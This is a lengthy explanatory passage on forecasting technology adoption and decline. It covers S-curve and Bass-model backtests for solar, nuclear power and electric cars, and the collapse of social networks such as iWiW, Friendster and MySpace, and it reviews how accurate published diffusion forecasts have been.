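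The 2025 *World Energy Outlook* again projects nearly flat solar additions, averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035 in its two scenarios, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The International Energy Agency's record is a good reason to suspect that this is too low. But the lower figure assumes only existing policies, and pv magazine reports that the agency expects trouble fitting so much solar power into electricity grids. These obstacles could turn out to be real this time.

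S-curves have also underestimated solar power, though by less. Wagenvoort fitted a curve to data up to 2010, when solar supplied 0.04% of the world's useful energy (the energy that reaches users as heat, light or motion after losses). By 2024 the share was 2.4%. Solar output stayed above the median forecast throughout and ended just below the top of the 95% range. For wind power, the same method slightly overestimated capacity and wind's share of useful energy, but not output.

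The thesis's median forecast for solar output in 2050 is about 80 PWh (petawatt-hours, or trillions of kilowatt-hours), roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today. Its 90% range runs from 13 to 470 PWh. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about the ceiling, which has little effect on the forecast for the next few years but a large effect later. If the ceiling is 26 TW (terawatts, or thousands of gigawatts) of capacity, solar reaches 5.5 TW in 2030 and 24.2 TW in 2049. If it is 40 TW, solar reaches those same levels in 2029 and 2039.

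Forecasters have also underestimated electric cars, which have a shorter record. Wagenvoort's corrected S-curve points to sustained growth, but the counts behind it come from years when many governments subsidized buyers, so they don't measure how many people would buy an electric car without a subsidy.

### Nuclear power

Solar power outgrew its forecasts, but nuclear power fell far short of what its early growth implied. Nuclear output grew by roughly 30% a year during its rapid expansion, and in the 1970s many people expected it to become a dominant source of energy. Wagenvoort's backtest, which used only data up to 1974, gave a median forecast for 2024 of about 11,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of useful energy. The actual figure was about 2,500 TWh.

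The thesis attributes the gap to three accidents and the regulation that followed. Growth in nuclear power dropped after Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, fell from about 15% a year to 5% after Chernobyl in 1986, and briefly turned negative after Fukushima in 2011. Nuclear power's share of the world's useful energy leveled off at about 4.5% around 1995 and is now about 3%.

A backtest with data up to 1984, when the first slowdown was visible, followed the later trend reasonably well. The 1974 data showed no sign of that slowdown, but the outcome still fell just inside the lower edge of the 95% range because the method allows for a very wide range of ceilings.

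Wagenvoort notes that such breaks are rare in the thesis's main dataset, partly because it includes only technologies with a complete S-curve. A technology that a government banned halfway up the curve would not appear, so a forecaster who relies on this dataset will underestimate the risk of interruption.

### Models with prices and product generations

The generalized Bass model, introduced in 1994, multiplies the ordinary Bass model's adoption rate by a factor x(t). In its usual form, x equals 1 while prices and advertising stay constant, and rises above 1 when the price falls or advertising grows. The running total of x replaces time in the solution of the ordinary Bass equation, so when x is 1.5 the product moves along its curve by a year and a half every year.

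Suppose the usual Bass model coefficients, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, already include the effect of a steadily falling price, which multiplies the adoption rate by x = 1.5. After five years, 33% of eventual buyers have bought. If the price keeps falling, 81% have bought by year ten. If the price stops falling in year five, x drops to 1 and only 68% have bought by then.

In both cases, though, the factor changes only how fast people adopt, and everyone up to the ceiling eventually buys. If the remaining households can't afford the product, adoption should stay at 33% until the price falls, but no value of x above zero produces that. A forecaster could make the ceiling depend on price as well, but would then have to estimate the effect from prices that have usually moved in only one direction.

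The Norton–Bass model of 1987 deals with successive versions of a product. For two generations, Langrené and colleagues give equations that amount to

S₁ = b₁F(t₁)(1 − F(t₂))

S₂ = F(t₂)(b₂ + b₁F(t₁))

S₁ and S₂ are the sales of the two generations, and t₁ and t₂ are the times since each launched. F is the ordinary Bass curve, which stays at zero until launch. Each b is the number of eventual adopters that a generation adds, multiplied by how often they buy. The second generation attracts new customers and gradually takes over the first generation's customers.

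Suppose the first generation would eventually sell 100 units a year, and the second launches in year six and adds a market of 50. With the same p and q as before, sales develop as follows.

| Year | First generation | Second generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 44 | 0 | 44 |
| 9 | 63 | 19 | 82 |
| 12 | 51 | 62 | 113 |
| 15 | 25 | 109 | 134 |

Someone tracking only the first generation would see sales peak at 63 and then collapse, even though every lost customer had moved to the newer version. A forecaster who fitted a single curve in year six would have no evidence of the second generation and would put the ceiling at about 100 instead of 150.

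Langrené and colleagues describe a later extension by Bass and Bass that separates first purchases from repeat purchases, and another by Altinkemer and Shen in which each company's market also depends on its rival, as with Sony and Microsoft.

All these repairs help explain past sales, because the prices and launch dates are already known. A forecaster has to supply future prices, the dates of later launches and the size of the markets those launches will open. A company may know some of this from its own plans, but an outsider rarely does, and nobody knows a competitor's plans ten years ahead.

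The extra terms also have to be estimated from the same short data series, and in Van den Bulte and Lilien's tests, adding such terms made the estimates drift more.

### Which errors better statistics could reduce

Some of these mistakes were avoidable at the time. The IEA could have used 2015 solar costs in its 2015 outlook and, after several years of flat forecasts that were too low, corrected for the pattern. The editors who drew the Wikipedia curves could have known there would be new things to write about without foreseeing any particular event. Cauwels and Sornette could have refitted their logistic curve without the latest count or two, as they did with the exponential one, to see how far the ceiling moved.

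Forecasters can also partly correct for a bias that runs in the same direction across dozens of technologies. Wagenvoort took technologies whose ceilings are now known and fitted a curve to each, supplying the true ceiling but using only data from before the technology reached 2.5% of it. The median fit still put the halfway date 7.9 years too late. With data up to 10% of the ceiling, the delay shrank to 1.6 years.

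Forecasters can also make their ranges more reliable. In the tests with data up to 10%, ranges meant to contain the halfway date 90% of the time contained it only 45% of the time. Wagenvoort widened them by an amount based on past forecast errors, which raised the figure to 76%, though the ranges were still too narrow.

None of this helps with a decision that nobody has made yet. Forecasters could not have learned the details of China's new auction rules from installation figures up to 2024, or foreseen Three Mile Island from more years of nuclear output before 1974. The best a forecaster can do is publish separate forecasts for different decisions, such as one with the subsidy and one without, or cover all the possibilities with a single wide range. Wagenvoort gives a single range for solar power in 2050, and its upper end is 36 times its lower end.

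## Why people leave a technology and why departures are hard to forecast

Solar panels usually stay on a roof for decades, but people can stop using a website at any time. A forecast of a website's users therefore needs a term for people leaving as well as an adoption curve. Researchers have tried several such terms, which imply very different declines.

| Exit term | Decline it predicts | Data that would test it |
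|---|---|---|
| None (logistic and Bass models) | None, since the total can only rise or level off | Counts of active users instead of sign-ups |
| Constant leaving rate | A steady percentage loss once few new people join | Each person's joining date and last visit |
| Leaving that spreads from former users | Slow, then fast, ending near zero unless people return | The dates on which each user's contacts left |
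| Leaving when too few friends remain | Small losses for years, then a cascade that may spare close-knit groups | Friend lists combined with last visits |
| Leaving for a rival | Begins when the rival takes up users' time, and may stop or end in collapse | The same people's use of both services |

A constant rate is the easiest of these to estimate, but it can't produce a sudden collapse. On iWiW, a Hungarian social network that closed in 2014, an average of 1.2% of users left each month between 2007 and 2012 (Koltai, Lőrincz and colleagues, 2025, *Do diversity and context collapse kill an online social network?*). At that rate, a site that gains no users loses about 13% of them a year and takes nearly five years to lose half, but iWiW lost most of its users in about two years.

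If people who quit a network prompt others to quit, as the 2014 Facebook forecast assumed, the network can collapse. In *Stochastic Modeling of the Decay Dynamics of Online Social Networks*, Abufouda and Zweig model this process for individual users. Each departure makes the leaver's contacts more likely to leave, especially those with strong ties to the leaver. They compared simulations with question-and-answer sites that Stack Exchange had closed for lack of activity. On one of these sites, members with few connections left first, so the remaining network became denser as it shrank, and the simulated networks did the same. But the model starts with a network that can only lose members, so it can't predict whether or when a healthy site will start to decline.

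### Do friends leave together?

Wu, Das Sarma and colleagues (2013), in *Arrival and Departure Dynamics in Social Networks*, studied an unnamed social network with over a billion friendships and counted users as gone after two months without logging in. Among pairs of friends who had both left, 61% had left within 200 days of each other, compared with 43% of random pairs. Friends also joined close together, though the gap was a little smaller (45% against 31%). As with adoption, some of this clustering could come from friends being alike or reacting to the same events.

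For users with twenty or more friends, the best predictor of leaving was the share of friends who were still active. Users with more than half their friends inactive were about ten times as likely to leave over the next three months as users with less than a tenth inactive. But about 65% of active users with no friends on the site were still there three months later.

Wu and colleagues also tried to predict who would leave in the first two months of 2011. Using each person's activity and friends, their method was right 75% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of leavers and stayers. In the real network, only about 10% of users left. If the method was equally accurate for both groups, then among 1,000 users it would flag 75 of the 100 leavers and 225 of the 900 stayers, so three out of four warnings would be false. That may be good enough for a company deciding whom to send a reminder,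 but the method also needs to know which friends are currently active, and nobody can know that three years ahead.

### Friendster

Friendster, launched in 2002, was one of the first large social networks. After many of its users moved to competing sites, it closed in 2011 and reopened as a gaming site. Garcia, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2013), in *Social Resilience in Online Communities*, used the Internet Archive's copy of Friendster's public pages, which covered 117 million users and 2.6 billion friendships.

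In one paper's model of a social networking site, users stay only while the benefit they get from friends on the site outweighs the effort of using it, so each user needs a minimum number of friends. If the minimum is three, everyone with fewer than three friends leaves. This takes some of the others below three, so they leave too, and the process continues until everyone who remains has at least three friends among those remaining. In the paper's small example, nine people remain after the first round and four after the later rounds. Someone with hundreds of friends can still lose them all if those friends have few connections of their own.

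Garcia and colleagues then asked how high the minimum number of friends would have to be for a network to lose 80% of its users. It was about 10 for Facebook and the blogging site LiveJournal, but above 60 for Friendster and Google's network Orkut. By this measure the networks that failed were sturdier than those that succeeded, so the friendship network alone doesn't explain which sites collapse. The Facebook figure comes from a sample of about 3 million users that probably misses some friendships, but the LiveJournal data cover nearly the whole site and give the same result.

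To reproduce Friendster's decline, Garcia and colleagues assumed that the minimum number of friends a user needed to stay rose by six a month, from 3 to 67, while users put up with a new interface and technical problems and Facebook grew. The result closely matched Google searches for Friendster, with an R² of 0.97. But they chose the start and end points from the decline itself, and they had no direct evidence that users suddenly needed 67 friends to stay. They acknowledge that they fitted the model after the fact.

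### iWiW

iWiW had 3.5 million active users in 2010, in a country of 10 million people. Facebook had opened in Hungary in 2008 and passed iWiW in popularity in October 2010. Török and Kertész (2017), in *Cascading collapse of online social networks*, had the registration date, last login and friendships of every iWiW user up to January 2013, which makes it one of the best-documented collapses.

For years, the total number of people who had left the site was about 210 times the square of the number of months since July 2006. This formula fitted almost perfectly until August 2010, when it gave about 500,000 departures. Extended to January 2013, it gives about 1.3 million, but by then roughly 3 million people had left, or 70% of the site's 4.3 million registered users.

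The researchers explain the break by two kinds of leaving. Users with fewer than about 130 friends typically left while some 90% of their friends were still active, so their friends' departures probably had little influence on them. Better-connected users typically stayed until only 40 to 50% of their friends were active. In the researchers' model, a slowly growing number of people leave for the rival on their own, and others follow about two weeks after too many of their ten or so closest friends have gone. Users differ in what share of those friends must remain active for them to stay, from 30% to 70%.

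A simplified calculation shows why such thresholds are hard to see in advance. Suppose everyone has ten close friends and leaves once fewer than half of them remain. When a random 20% of users have gone, fewer than one in 100 of the remaining users have lost more than half their friends. When 40% have gone, the share rises to one in six. Simulations by Török and Kertész with and without the friend effect give similar results until around the middle of 2010, so departures before then could not have shown a forecaster that a cascade was possible.

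Lőrincz, Koltai and colleagues (2017), in *Collapse of an Online Social Network*, found that people on the edge of the network tended to leave first, although one might expect the best-connected users to discover Facebook first and take everyone else with them. They studied "early leavers", who quit while at least 90% of their friends were still active. The odds of leaving early were 39% lower for people with 200 connections than for people with 100. People whose friends mostly knew one another were more likely to leave early, perhaps because they could easily keep in touch elsewhere. In the 2019 journal version, *Collapse of an online social network*, they reached the same conclusions and found that how early people had joined was only a secondary factor.

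Koltai and colleagues followed about 10,000 iWiW users month by month. Adding the share of inactive friends to their statistical model raised its pseudo-R², a measure of explanatory power, from about 12% to 19%. Friends' inactivity helped explain who left and when, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

### Which websites keep their users

Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling and Predicting the Growth and Death of Membership-based Websites*, treats leaving as something people can reverse. Active members become inactive at a rate β, and active members draw inactive ones back at a rate α, for example by posting things that bring their friends to the site. Once everyone in the potential audience C has joined at some point, the number of active members A follows

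dA/dt = A[α(1 − A/C) − β]

If α is larger than β, activity settles at C(1 − β/α). Otherwise it falls to zero, however much the company spends on advertising. Half the members are active when α is twice β, but only a fifth are when α is 1.25 times β, and a 20% drop in α from that point empties the site. Small changes therefore matter most for a site where α is only slightly larger than β.

Ribeiro tested the model on daily visitor estimates for 22 websites from the analytics company Alexa, covering 2007 to 2013. He fitted the early part of each series, used a few more months to choose among the fits, and forecast the rest. Using data in which Facebook reached 37% of active internet users a day, most of the fits correctly predicted that it would level off at around 45%. The version of the paper with this forecast dates from January 2014, the same month the Princeton paper predicted Facebook's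 collapse. The model also correctly predicted that sites such as Formspring and 12seconds.tv would fade, but it underestimated LinkedIn and the *Huffington Post*.

This is a much better test than fitting a curve to a finished collapse, but Ribeiro notes that the model can classify a site as doomed only if its daily visitors are already falling. It can help predict how far a decline will go, but not which growing sites will decline. Ribeiro also chose many of the failed sites from a list of failed startups, so the results don't show how often websites fail.

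Ribeiro also tried letting inactive members return on their own at a constant rate. Under that rule alone, a site can never die. Adding it to the original model improved the fit but made the forecasts worse.

### Why MySpace lost its users

MySpace was the most visited social network in the world from 2005 until early 2008. It was valued at more than $12 billion in 2008 and later sold for $35 million, according to the course page *Why did some online social networks collapse?* (2021). Researchers who interviewed young people at the time found that many saw MySpace as a place for teenagers and Facebook as more grown-up, and some switched when they started college. Others preferred Facebook's plainer design or thought it was safer.

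Ribeiro and Faloutsos (2014), in *Modeling Website Popularity Competition in the Attention-Activity Marketplace*, argue that such preferences can't be the main reason. MySpace's daily visitors were stable in 2007, when teenagers were supposedly abandoning it. In July 2008 its traffic dropped along with that of three other networks, Hi5, Friendster and Multiply. That month Facebook began testing a redesign that put a stream of friends' updates in front of users.

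Their explanation is that people have limited time for social networks. Many MySpace users already used Facebook too, which did little harm to MySpace until the new Facebook took up more of their time. They then posted less on MySpace, which gave others less reason to visit and post, so activity kept falling. In the model, a rival can grow without hurting a site as long as people have time for both.

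Ribeiro and Faloutsos fitted this model to about two years of data and accurately forecast the next four years of MySpace's decline. They estimated that the redesign cut the time people spent on MySpace by 88%. The estimates were 95% for Hi5 and 99% for Friendster but only 24% for Multiply, so the model predicted that Multiply would survive. Its traffic held up as forecast until the site shut down in May 2013, a closure that no model of users' behavior could predict.

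The estimates of lost time deserve less trust than the traffic forecasts, because the researchers inferred how long people spent on these sites from daily visitors and never observed it. They warn readers to interpret the fitted values carefully, since the model has many hidden quantities and the data begin when MySpace was already four years old. For example, their estimate of Facebook's potential audience is 77% of internet users when they fit Facebook against MySpace, 64% against Multiply and 59% against Hi5 or Friendster. They give no confidence intervals, and the data leave out smartphones, which they argue mattered little in those early years.

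Four sites dropping together is still good evidence of a shared cause, and Facebook is the obvious candidate, but the evidence is weaker because Alexa also began adding undisclosed data sources in 2008. The number of new MySpace members was also already falling by the middle of 2007. Most likely, MySpace had nearly run out of new users when Facebook became a better way to spend the same time.

### How leaving differs from recovery

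People who recover from measles are immune and no longer infectious, but former users of a website can return, so researchers have to decide when to count them as gone. Wu and colleagues counted users as gone after two months of inactivity, and under that rule someone who logs in every ten weeks is counted as leaving and rejoining about five times a year. The iWiW studies used each user's last login instead, which avoids that problem but requires data that run until nearly everyone has stopped using the site.

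People can use several services at once, so joining a rival is a poor measure of leaving. Ribeiro and Faloutsos estimated that MySpace users were about twice as likely as the average person to join Facebook. On iWiW, people whose friends formed separate circles tended to stay longer, and Koltai and colleagues suggest that some kept iWiW for one circle and used Facebook for another.

Finally, people can use a service less without quitting. Suppose a site has 100 million users who all visit every day, and half of them cut back to one visit a month. The site still has 100 million monthly users, but its daily users fall to about 52 million. A model with one group of "infected" people can't describe both figures.

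The moves away from Twitter, now called X, show why departures are hard to forecast. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, many users opened accounts on Mastodon, a similar service that runs on independent servers. Mastodon had about 500,000 active users before the purchase and more than 2.5 million in early December, the Guardian reported in *Elon Musk drove more than a million people to Mastodon* (January 2023). By the first week of January the number had fallen to about 1.8 million, so roughly a third of the increase disappeared within about a month. These totals don't show how many people went back to Twitter, and many had never left it. *Flocking to Mastodon* (He, Zia and colleagues, 2023) studied 136,009 people who joined Mastodon from Twitter and found that they used the two services in parallel and discussed different topics on each.

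Bluesky, another service modeled on Twitter, attracted a later wave. Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2025), in *Why Academics Are Leaving Twitter for Bluesky*, tracked about 300,000 academics and found that 18% had moved between 2023 and early 2025. Those who found more of their old Twitter contacts on Bluesky stayed more active there. In about two thirds of cases the move looked like simple contagion, where one contact is enough. Well-connected iWiW users waited until about half their friends had gone, but they were giving up their old network, whereas opening a second free account takes little effort. A forecaster who treated every new Bluesky account as a departure from X would overestimate how fast X was shrinking.

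### What can be forecast

Companies can get an early warning by following people who joined in the same month and checking how many are still active later. Suppose a service has 4 million users and gains 1 million a month. Its existing users leave at 10% a month, but newcomers leave at 20%. The total rises to about 5.8 million over nine months, which looks healthy, then falls toward 5 million, half the level it would have approached if newcomers had also left at 10%. The company could see the newcomers' higher leaving rate within two or three months.

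Forecasting departures from early user data works well for products that people try and drop, but less well for a site that loses its users to a rival. In a sample of 250,000 MySpace accounts, people who joined in 2007 dropped out at the same rate as those who joined in 2006, and those who joined in 2008, the year the decline began, were more committed than either group. Török and Kertész found that the number of new users on iWiW, a Hungarian social network, held at 40,000 to 60,000 a month until the end of 2011, with no early sign of the site's collapse.

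The loss of friends from the site gave more warning on iWiW. For years, the average person who left had lost about 0.2 friends from the site in the preceding week. That number began rising quickly in late 2010, while the site was still near its peak. On Friendster, the share of newcomers who connected only to the loosely tied edge of the network rose above half before the site reached 80 million accounts. Part of that rise may reflect when the Internet Archive copied the site, since people who joined shortly before then had less time to make friends.

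Török and Kertész argue that the number of friends lost can be used to predict the date of a collapse. In their data, this number grows in proportion to (t_c − t)^−1.25, where t is the current date and t_c is the date of the collapse, so it rises by a factor of about 2.4 each time the remaining time halves. The best-fitting collapse date is February 2013, but their data end in January 2013, when most users had already left, and they report no forecast from earlier data. Last logins also cluster at the end of any such record because everyone still active has logged in recently, which could account for part of the final surge.

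A real forecast would have to estimate t_c from the early, gradual part of the curve, where moving t_c by a few months barely changes the numbers. It would also have to assume that neither company did anything new. In Ribeiro and Faloutsos's model, MySpace would have kept its users if Facebook had not changed its design in July 2008. MySpace's traffic before that month contained no sign that the change was coming.

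## How accurate diffusion forecasts have been and which methods do better

The Bass model owes much of its fame to a forecast of when US color television sales would peak, which was good but less clear-cut than its reputation. Bass's 1969 paper introducing the model put the peak in 1968, and sales did dip at the end of the decade. But they climbed to new highs in the 1970s, partly because households bought second sets and replaced old ones, purchases the model does not include.

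The usual estimation errors also affect the date of the peak less than any other part of a Bass forecast. In the earlier example, they moved it by only about five months. And one famous success can't show how often such forecasts come true, since people retell it because the forecast came true.

### Early failures abroad

The model did worse in other countries. Heeler and Hustad (1980), in *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, reported that its estimates were unstable when there were few data, that conditions differed between countries, and that it consistently predicted too early a peak in first purchases. The early peaks fit Van den Bulte and Lilien's later tests, in which fitted ceilings were usually too low.

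*Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns* contrasts the model's successes in the United States with international attempts that were "relatively unsuccessful". It also criticizes the common assumption that a product will spread in one country much as it did in another. Small differences in the coefficients can shift the peak by years. With the average values p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, new adoptions peak after 6.2 years. If people abroad imitate each other just as much but are only a third as likely to adopt on their own each year (p = 0.01), the peak comes after 9.3 years. A company that planned its foreign factories around the American curve would build them about three years too early.

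### Choosing among 29 curves

Researchers responded partly by inventing more curves. Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological forecasting*, counted 29 models proposed for technological forecasting and sorted them into three classes by the stage at which growth is fastest. To choose among them, they looked at how well each fitted the data and whether its estimates stayed stable.

Meade and Islam found it easier to identify the right class of model than the single best model on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They therefore averaged the forecasts of several plausible models, and the averages tended to beat the individual forecasts. An average can beat both forecasts when they err in opposite directions. If one curve forecasts 80 sales and another forecasts 130, and actual sales are 100, the average of 105 is closer than either. If the curves instead forecast 60 and 80, the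 average of 70 is closer than the worse forecast but not the better one.

Meade and Islam (2006), in *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation*, reviewed 25 years of this research. The main models were in place by 1970, and later work had mostly made them more flexible by adding prices, several countries or successive product generations. Meade and Islam concluded that few research questions had been settled. Greater flexibility had not reliably improved forecasts, as Bemmaor and Lee found when they tested their more general model.

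According to *Beyond diffusion*, which proposes a model of new durables based on what households can afford, the Bass model's forecasts are inaccurate before the sales peak, and especially before the point of inflection. If that point is when yearly sales stop accelerating, it comes about three years after launch with the model's average coefficients, when 15% of eventual buyers have bought. Companies usually have to decide before then how much to invest.

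### A straight line, a panel of managers and a model of households

A forecasting model should at least predict better than a straight line drawn through past data. MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, made that comparison for 25 technologies that were losing ground to newer ones. Declines mirror adoption, so the same equations apply, but the results may not carry over fully to growing technologies, whose maximum level of adoption is unknown.

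MacRae fitted four standard models, and the Bass and logistic curves did best. He also rescaled the 25 declines to a common size and length and averaged them, which gave forecasts about as accurate as those two. He then asked an online panel of 250 British managers with forecasting experience to extend 12 of the series. Managers who saw the data as a table did better than every fitted model and better than managers who saw it as a graph. Over short horizons, a straight line through the last three observations matched or beat all these methods.

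A small example shows why the line forecasts well and where it stops working. Suppose use of an old technology declines along a logistic curve at a rate of 0.5 a year, and the last three yearly counts are 73%, 62% and 50% of peak use.

| Years ahead | Actual use (% of peak) | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 39 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 |
| 5 | 8 | −8 |

The line's forecast stays within three points for three years, and any curve with uncertain coefficients would struggle to do better. But by year five the line predicts a negative number of users, so a short backtest can't show whether a model has captured the shape of the curve.

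Much more detailed models have also beaten the Bass curve. The 2026 solar study, *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, used records of individual homes in Austin, Texas. Its main model assumes that each household compares installing panels now with waiting, given the cost after rebates, expected electricity savings and the number of neighbors within a mile who have panels. The researchers fitted this model and four others to 33 quarters of data, from 2004 to early 2012, and compared their forecasts for the next five quarters.

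| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Households that look ahead and respond to neighbors | 16% |
| Statistical model of each household's chance of installing | 22% |
| Households that expect no new neighbors to install | 26% |
| Households that consider only the present quarter | 43% |
| Bass model of total installations | 47% |

The 16% figure is somewhat flattering because the researchers tried about 30 versions of their model and picked the one with the smallest error in the same five quarters, but tried only one version of the Bass model. Still, all twelve versions in their main comparison beat the Bass model, whose forecasts were off by 106 installations a quarter. The versions that took account of neighbors were off by 32 to 49, and those that ignored neighbors by 68 to 86. Accounting for contagion improved the forecasts, although neighbors may also install panels at the same time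 for shared reasons, such as a local installer's sales campaign.

The household model used far more information than the Bass model, including house values, roof sites and the rebate schedule. Forecasters rarely have such records for a new technology, especially for a whole country. The household model's test was also fairly easy because rebates in Austin had been falling about as fast as the price of panels, so households' costs stayed roughly flat.

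### One curve for 120 technologies

The best evidence that adoption is predictable comes from Wagenvoort and colleagues, who backtested forecasts on 120 technologies, from canals and sewing machines to mobile phones. Their starting point is a generalized logistic equation known as the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

dY/dt = kY(1 − (Y/L)^β)

Y is the level of adoption, L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and β (beta) controls the curve's shape. When β is 1, the curve is logistic. As β shrinks toward zero, with the growth rate rescaled to match, the curve approaches the Gompertz curve. The researchers found that a single value of β, two thirds, suited the whole collection. The resulting curve is steepest at about 46% of its ceiling, which is between the steepest points of the Gompertz and logistic curves, and it levels off more slowly than a logistic curve.

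To compare technologies of very different sizes and speeds, they divided each series by its estimated ceiling and measured time in units of its growth rate. The 120 histories then lay close to one curve, which accounted for 93% of the variation. That is a fit made in hindsight. The forecasting test was separate and had four steps:

1. Cut off each series when adoption reached 5, 10, 25 or 50% of its eventual ceiling. For the 5% test, only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough early data.
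2. Start from broad assumptions about the ceiling, growth rate, timing and noise, the same for every technology except that the timing depends on the growth so far. The ceiling is most likely to be about 36 times current adoption, but much lower and much higher values remain possible.
3. Use the data to find 10,000 plausible combinations of these quantities, and project each one forward. The middle projection is the forecast, and the spread gives its range.
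4. Compare the forecast with what happened, and repeat with logistic and Gompertz curves.

The table gives the results as typical error factors, averaged over the rest of each curve. A factor of 2 means the forecast was double or half the actual figure.

| Adoption when forecast | Shared curve | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
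| 50% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

According to the study's summary, forecasts made at 5% adoption are typically within a factor of two, which is a little generous. Their typical error was a factor of 1.5 when adoption reached 10% of the ceiling, 2.8 at half the ceiling and 2.4 at the ceiling. Even a factor of 2.5 is impressive for forecasts that in some cases reached up to a century ahead, but a manufacturer choosing the size of a factory might still find them useless.

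From 10% adoption onward, Gompertz forecasts had the smallest typical errors. The researchers still preferred the shared curve because Gompertz forecasts tended to be too low, by almost half when made at 5% adoption, and their ranges were badly overconfident. Giving each technology its own value of β left the central forecasts about as accurate but made the ranges worse, because a single short series has too little data to estimate another parameter reliably.

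A Bass model set to peak at nearly the same stage, 46.4%, did much worse and forecast far too little adoption. The researchers did not adapt their starting assumptions to the Bass model, so they drew no strong conclusion about Bass models in general.

Even the shared curve's ranges were too narrow, especially at the top. For forecasts made at 5% adoption, the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Widening the ranges to allow for past errors cut the largest gap to 14 points. For a forecast made at 10% adoption, this correction raises an upper limit of twice the central forecast to 6.6 times, and reduces a lower limit of half to about a third. Estimating the correction without the technology under test gave almost the same result, so the correction doesn't depend on any one technology's history.

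### Which technologies the data leave out

Wagenvoort and colleagues began with 1,362 series and kept fewer than one in ten. Some exclusions were harmless, such as 302 duplicates of the same technology. But they also dropped 404 series with fewer than ten observations, 290 that had not reached 80% of their estimated ceiling and 211 with too little early data. The remaining technologies had all completed an S-curve, and somebody had thought them worth measuring from early on. These data can show how fast a successful technology approaches its ceiling, but not how likely a new one is to succeed.

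Studying only successful products can greatly inflate the expected ceiling on adoption. Suppose one in five products reaches 60% of households and the other four stall at 2%. The average ceiling across all launches is about 14%, but someone who studied only the successful products would expect 60%. The researchers acknowledge that their data lean toward successes and that forecasts for other technologies could be less accurate. They got similar results when they repeated the analysis with 34 of the series they had discarded on partly subjective grounds. But those series had also passed the earlier filters, so the check doesn't account for the missing failures.

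The data also leave out decline. The researchers found a possible final phase of decline in 306 series, checked each one by eye, and cut the observations after the decline began. The cleaned series for sailing ships ends in 1889, and the one for cigarettes smoked per American ends in 1967. A forecaster using this method in either year would have predicted a stable level, when both were about to fall. If the data for MySpace were cut the same way, they would show it reaching a ceiling but not its later decline.

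Finally, the test was not fully blind, because the researchers chose the shape of the curve and checked their starting assumptions using complete histories, including the years they then forecast. They believe the effect is small because the same choices apply to all 120 technologies.

### What the better methods do before the halfway point

Most methods that improve on a single fitted curve use evidence from earlier technologies, combine several models, give ranges instead of a single number, update as data arrive, or do several of these. They help at different stages, and only evidence from earlier technologies adds much information about the adoption ceiling while growth is still accelerating.

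Forecasters can borrow from earlier products by averaging two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one. Suppose a forecaster estimates from early sales that 20% of households will eventually buy a new appliance, but this estimate is typically off by a factor of two. Comparable appliances ended up in about 60% of homes, typically within a factor of 1.25. Averaging the two on a logarithmic scale, weighted by precision, gives a ceiling of 54%, with about 90% of the weight on the earlier products. Two years later, the estimate from sales is 40%, now typically within a factor of 1.1. The combined estimate drops to 43%, with only 15% of the weight on the earlier products.

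This approach is risky because the first forecast depends almost entirely on which products count as comparable and whether failures are among them. Sultan and colleagues used averages from published studies as their starting point, so their forecasts also depended on which products those studies had included. *New Models from Old* describes a way to learn from products that are not very similar. It estimates how much the Bass coefficients vary from one product to another, then uses that spread as the starting assumption for a new product. If past products differ widely, the method gives them less weight and relies on the new sales figures sooner.

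The time between a product's development and its launch can help forecast its sales. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that products with a longer delay had a lower coefficient of innovation and took longer to reach peak sales. Adding this delay to a forecast based partly on earlier products significantly improved predictions early in the life cycle.

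Combining models is less reliable early in adoption. In the 120-technology test, logistic forecasts made at 10% adoption were typically about 22% too high and Gompertz forecasts about 28% too low, so averaging the two would have canceled much of the error. At 5% adoption, the logistic, Gompertz and shared curves were all typically too low. The logistic and shared curves were only slightly low, so averaging in the Gompertz forecasts would have made them worse.

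Ranges don't make the central forecast more accurate, but before the halfway point they are often the most useful part of a forecast. A company can build a factory in stages if it knows that demand might be a third of the forecast or six times as high. The 120-technology test shows that even a careful statistical method produces ranges that are too narrow unless they are checked against many past outcomes.

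Updating a forecast as adoption grows reduces errors steadily but slowly. In the same test, the typical error factor fell from 2.5 at 5% adoption to 1.8 at 25% and 1.4 at 50%. However, forecasts of the final level were better from 5% adoption than from 10 or 25%. The researchers attribute this to their broad assumption about the ceiling, which is reasonable for a young technology but much too high for one already a quarter of the way to its final level. When they tightened the assumption to suit the stage of adoption, the forecasts improved. Analysts often know enough about the stage to do this, because a visible slowdown in growth is a sign that the technology is past its first few percent of adoption.

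Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, forecast the adoption of privately owned battery-electric cars in Germany. They took starting ranges for p and q from published Bass estimates for many products, then updated them with quarterly counts of these cars from July 2020 to January 2026. By the peak-time formula, the middle of the starting ranges (p of about 0.003 and q of about 0.25) implies that new adoptions peak about 17 years after launch, in the late 2030s. After the updates, the forecast peak is around 2056, almost two decades later.

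The updates also made the result less dependent on the starting values. When Maier and Scherer repeated the exercise with starting values from a smaller set of studies on electric cars, the two initial forecasts differed clearly but nearly agreed after the updates. An ordinary fit that ignored the uncertainty in p and q gave ranges that were far too narrow and shifted drastically as new data arrived.

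Their method could not estimate the ceiling, however, because the early data contained too little information about it. Maier and Scherer instead set it by hand at 41 million cars, assuming that most private cars will eventually be electric. Other ceilings gave similar updated forecasts up to 2040, but the data don't support any of them as the level where adoption will stop. Maier and Scherer write that reliable long-term forecasts at the start of diffusion are probably impossible. Unlike the backtests on mature technologies, their 2040 forecast can't yet be checked against the outcome.

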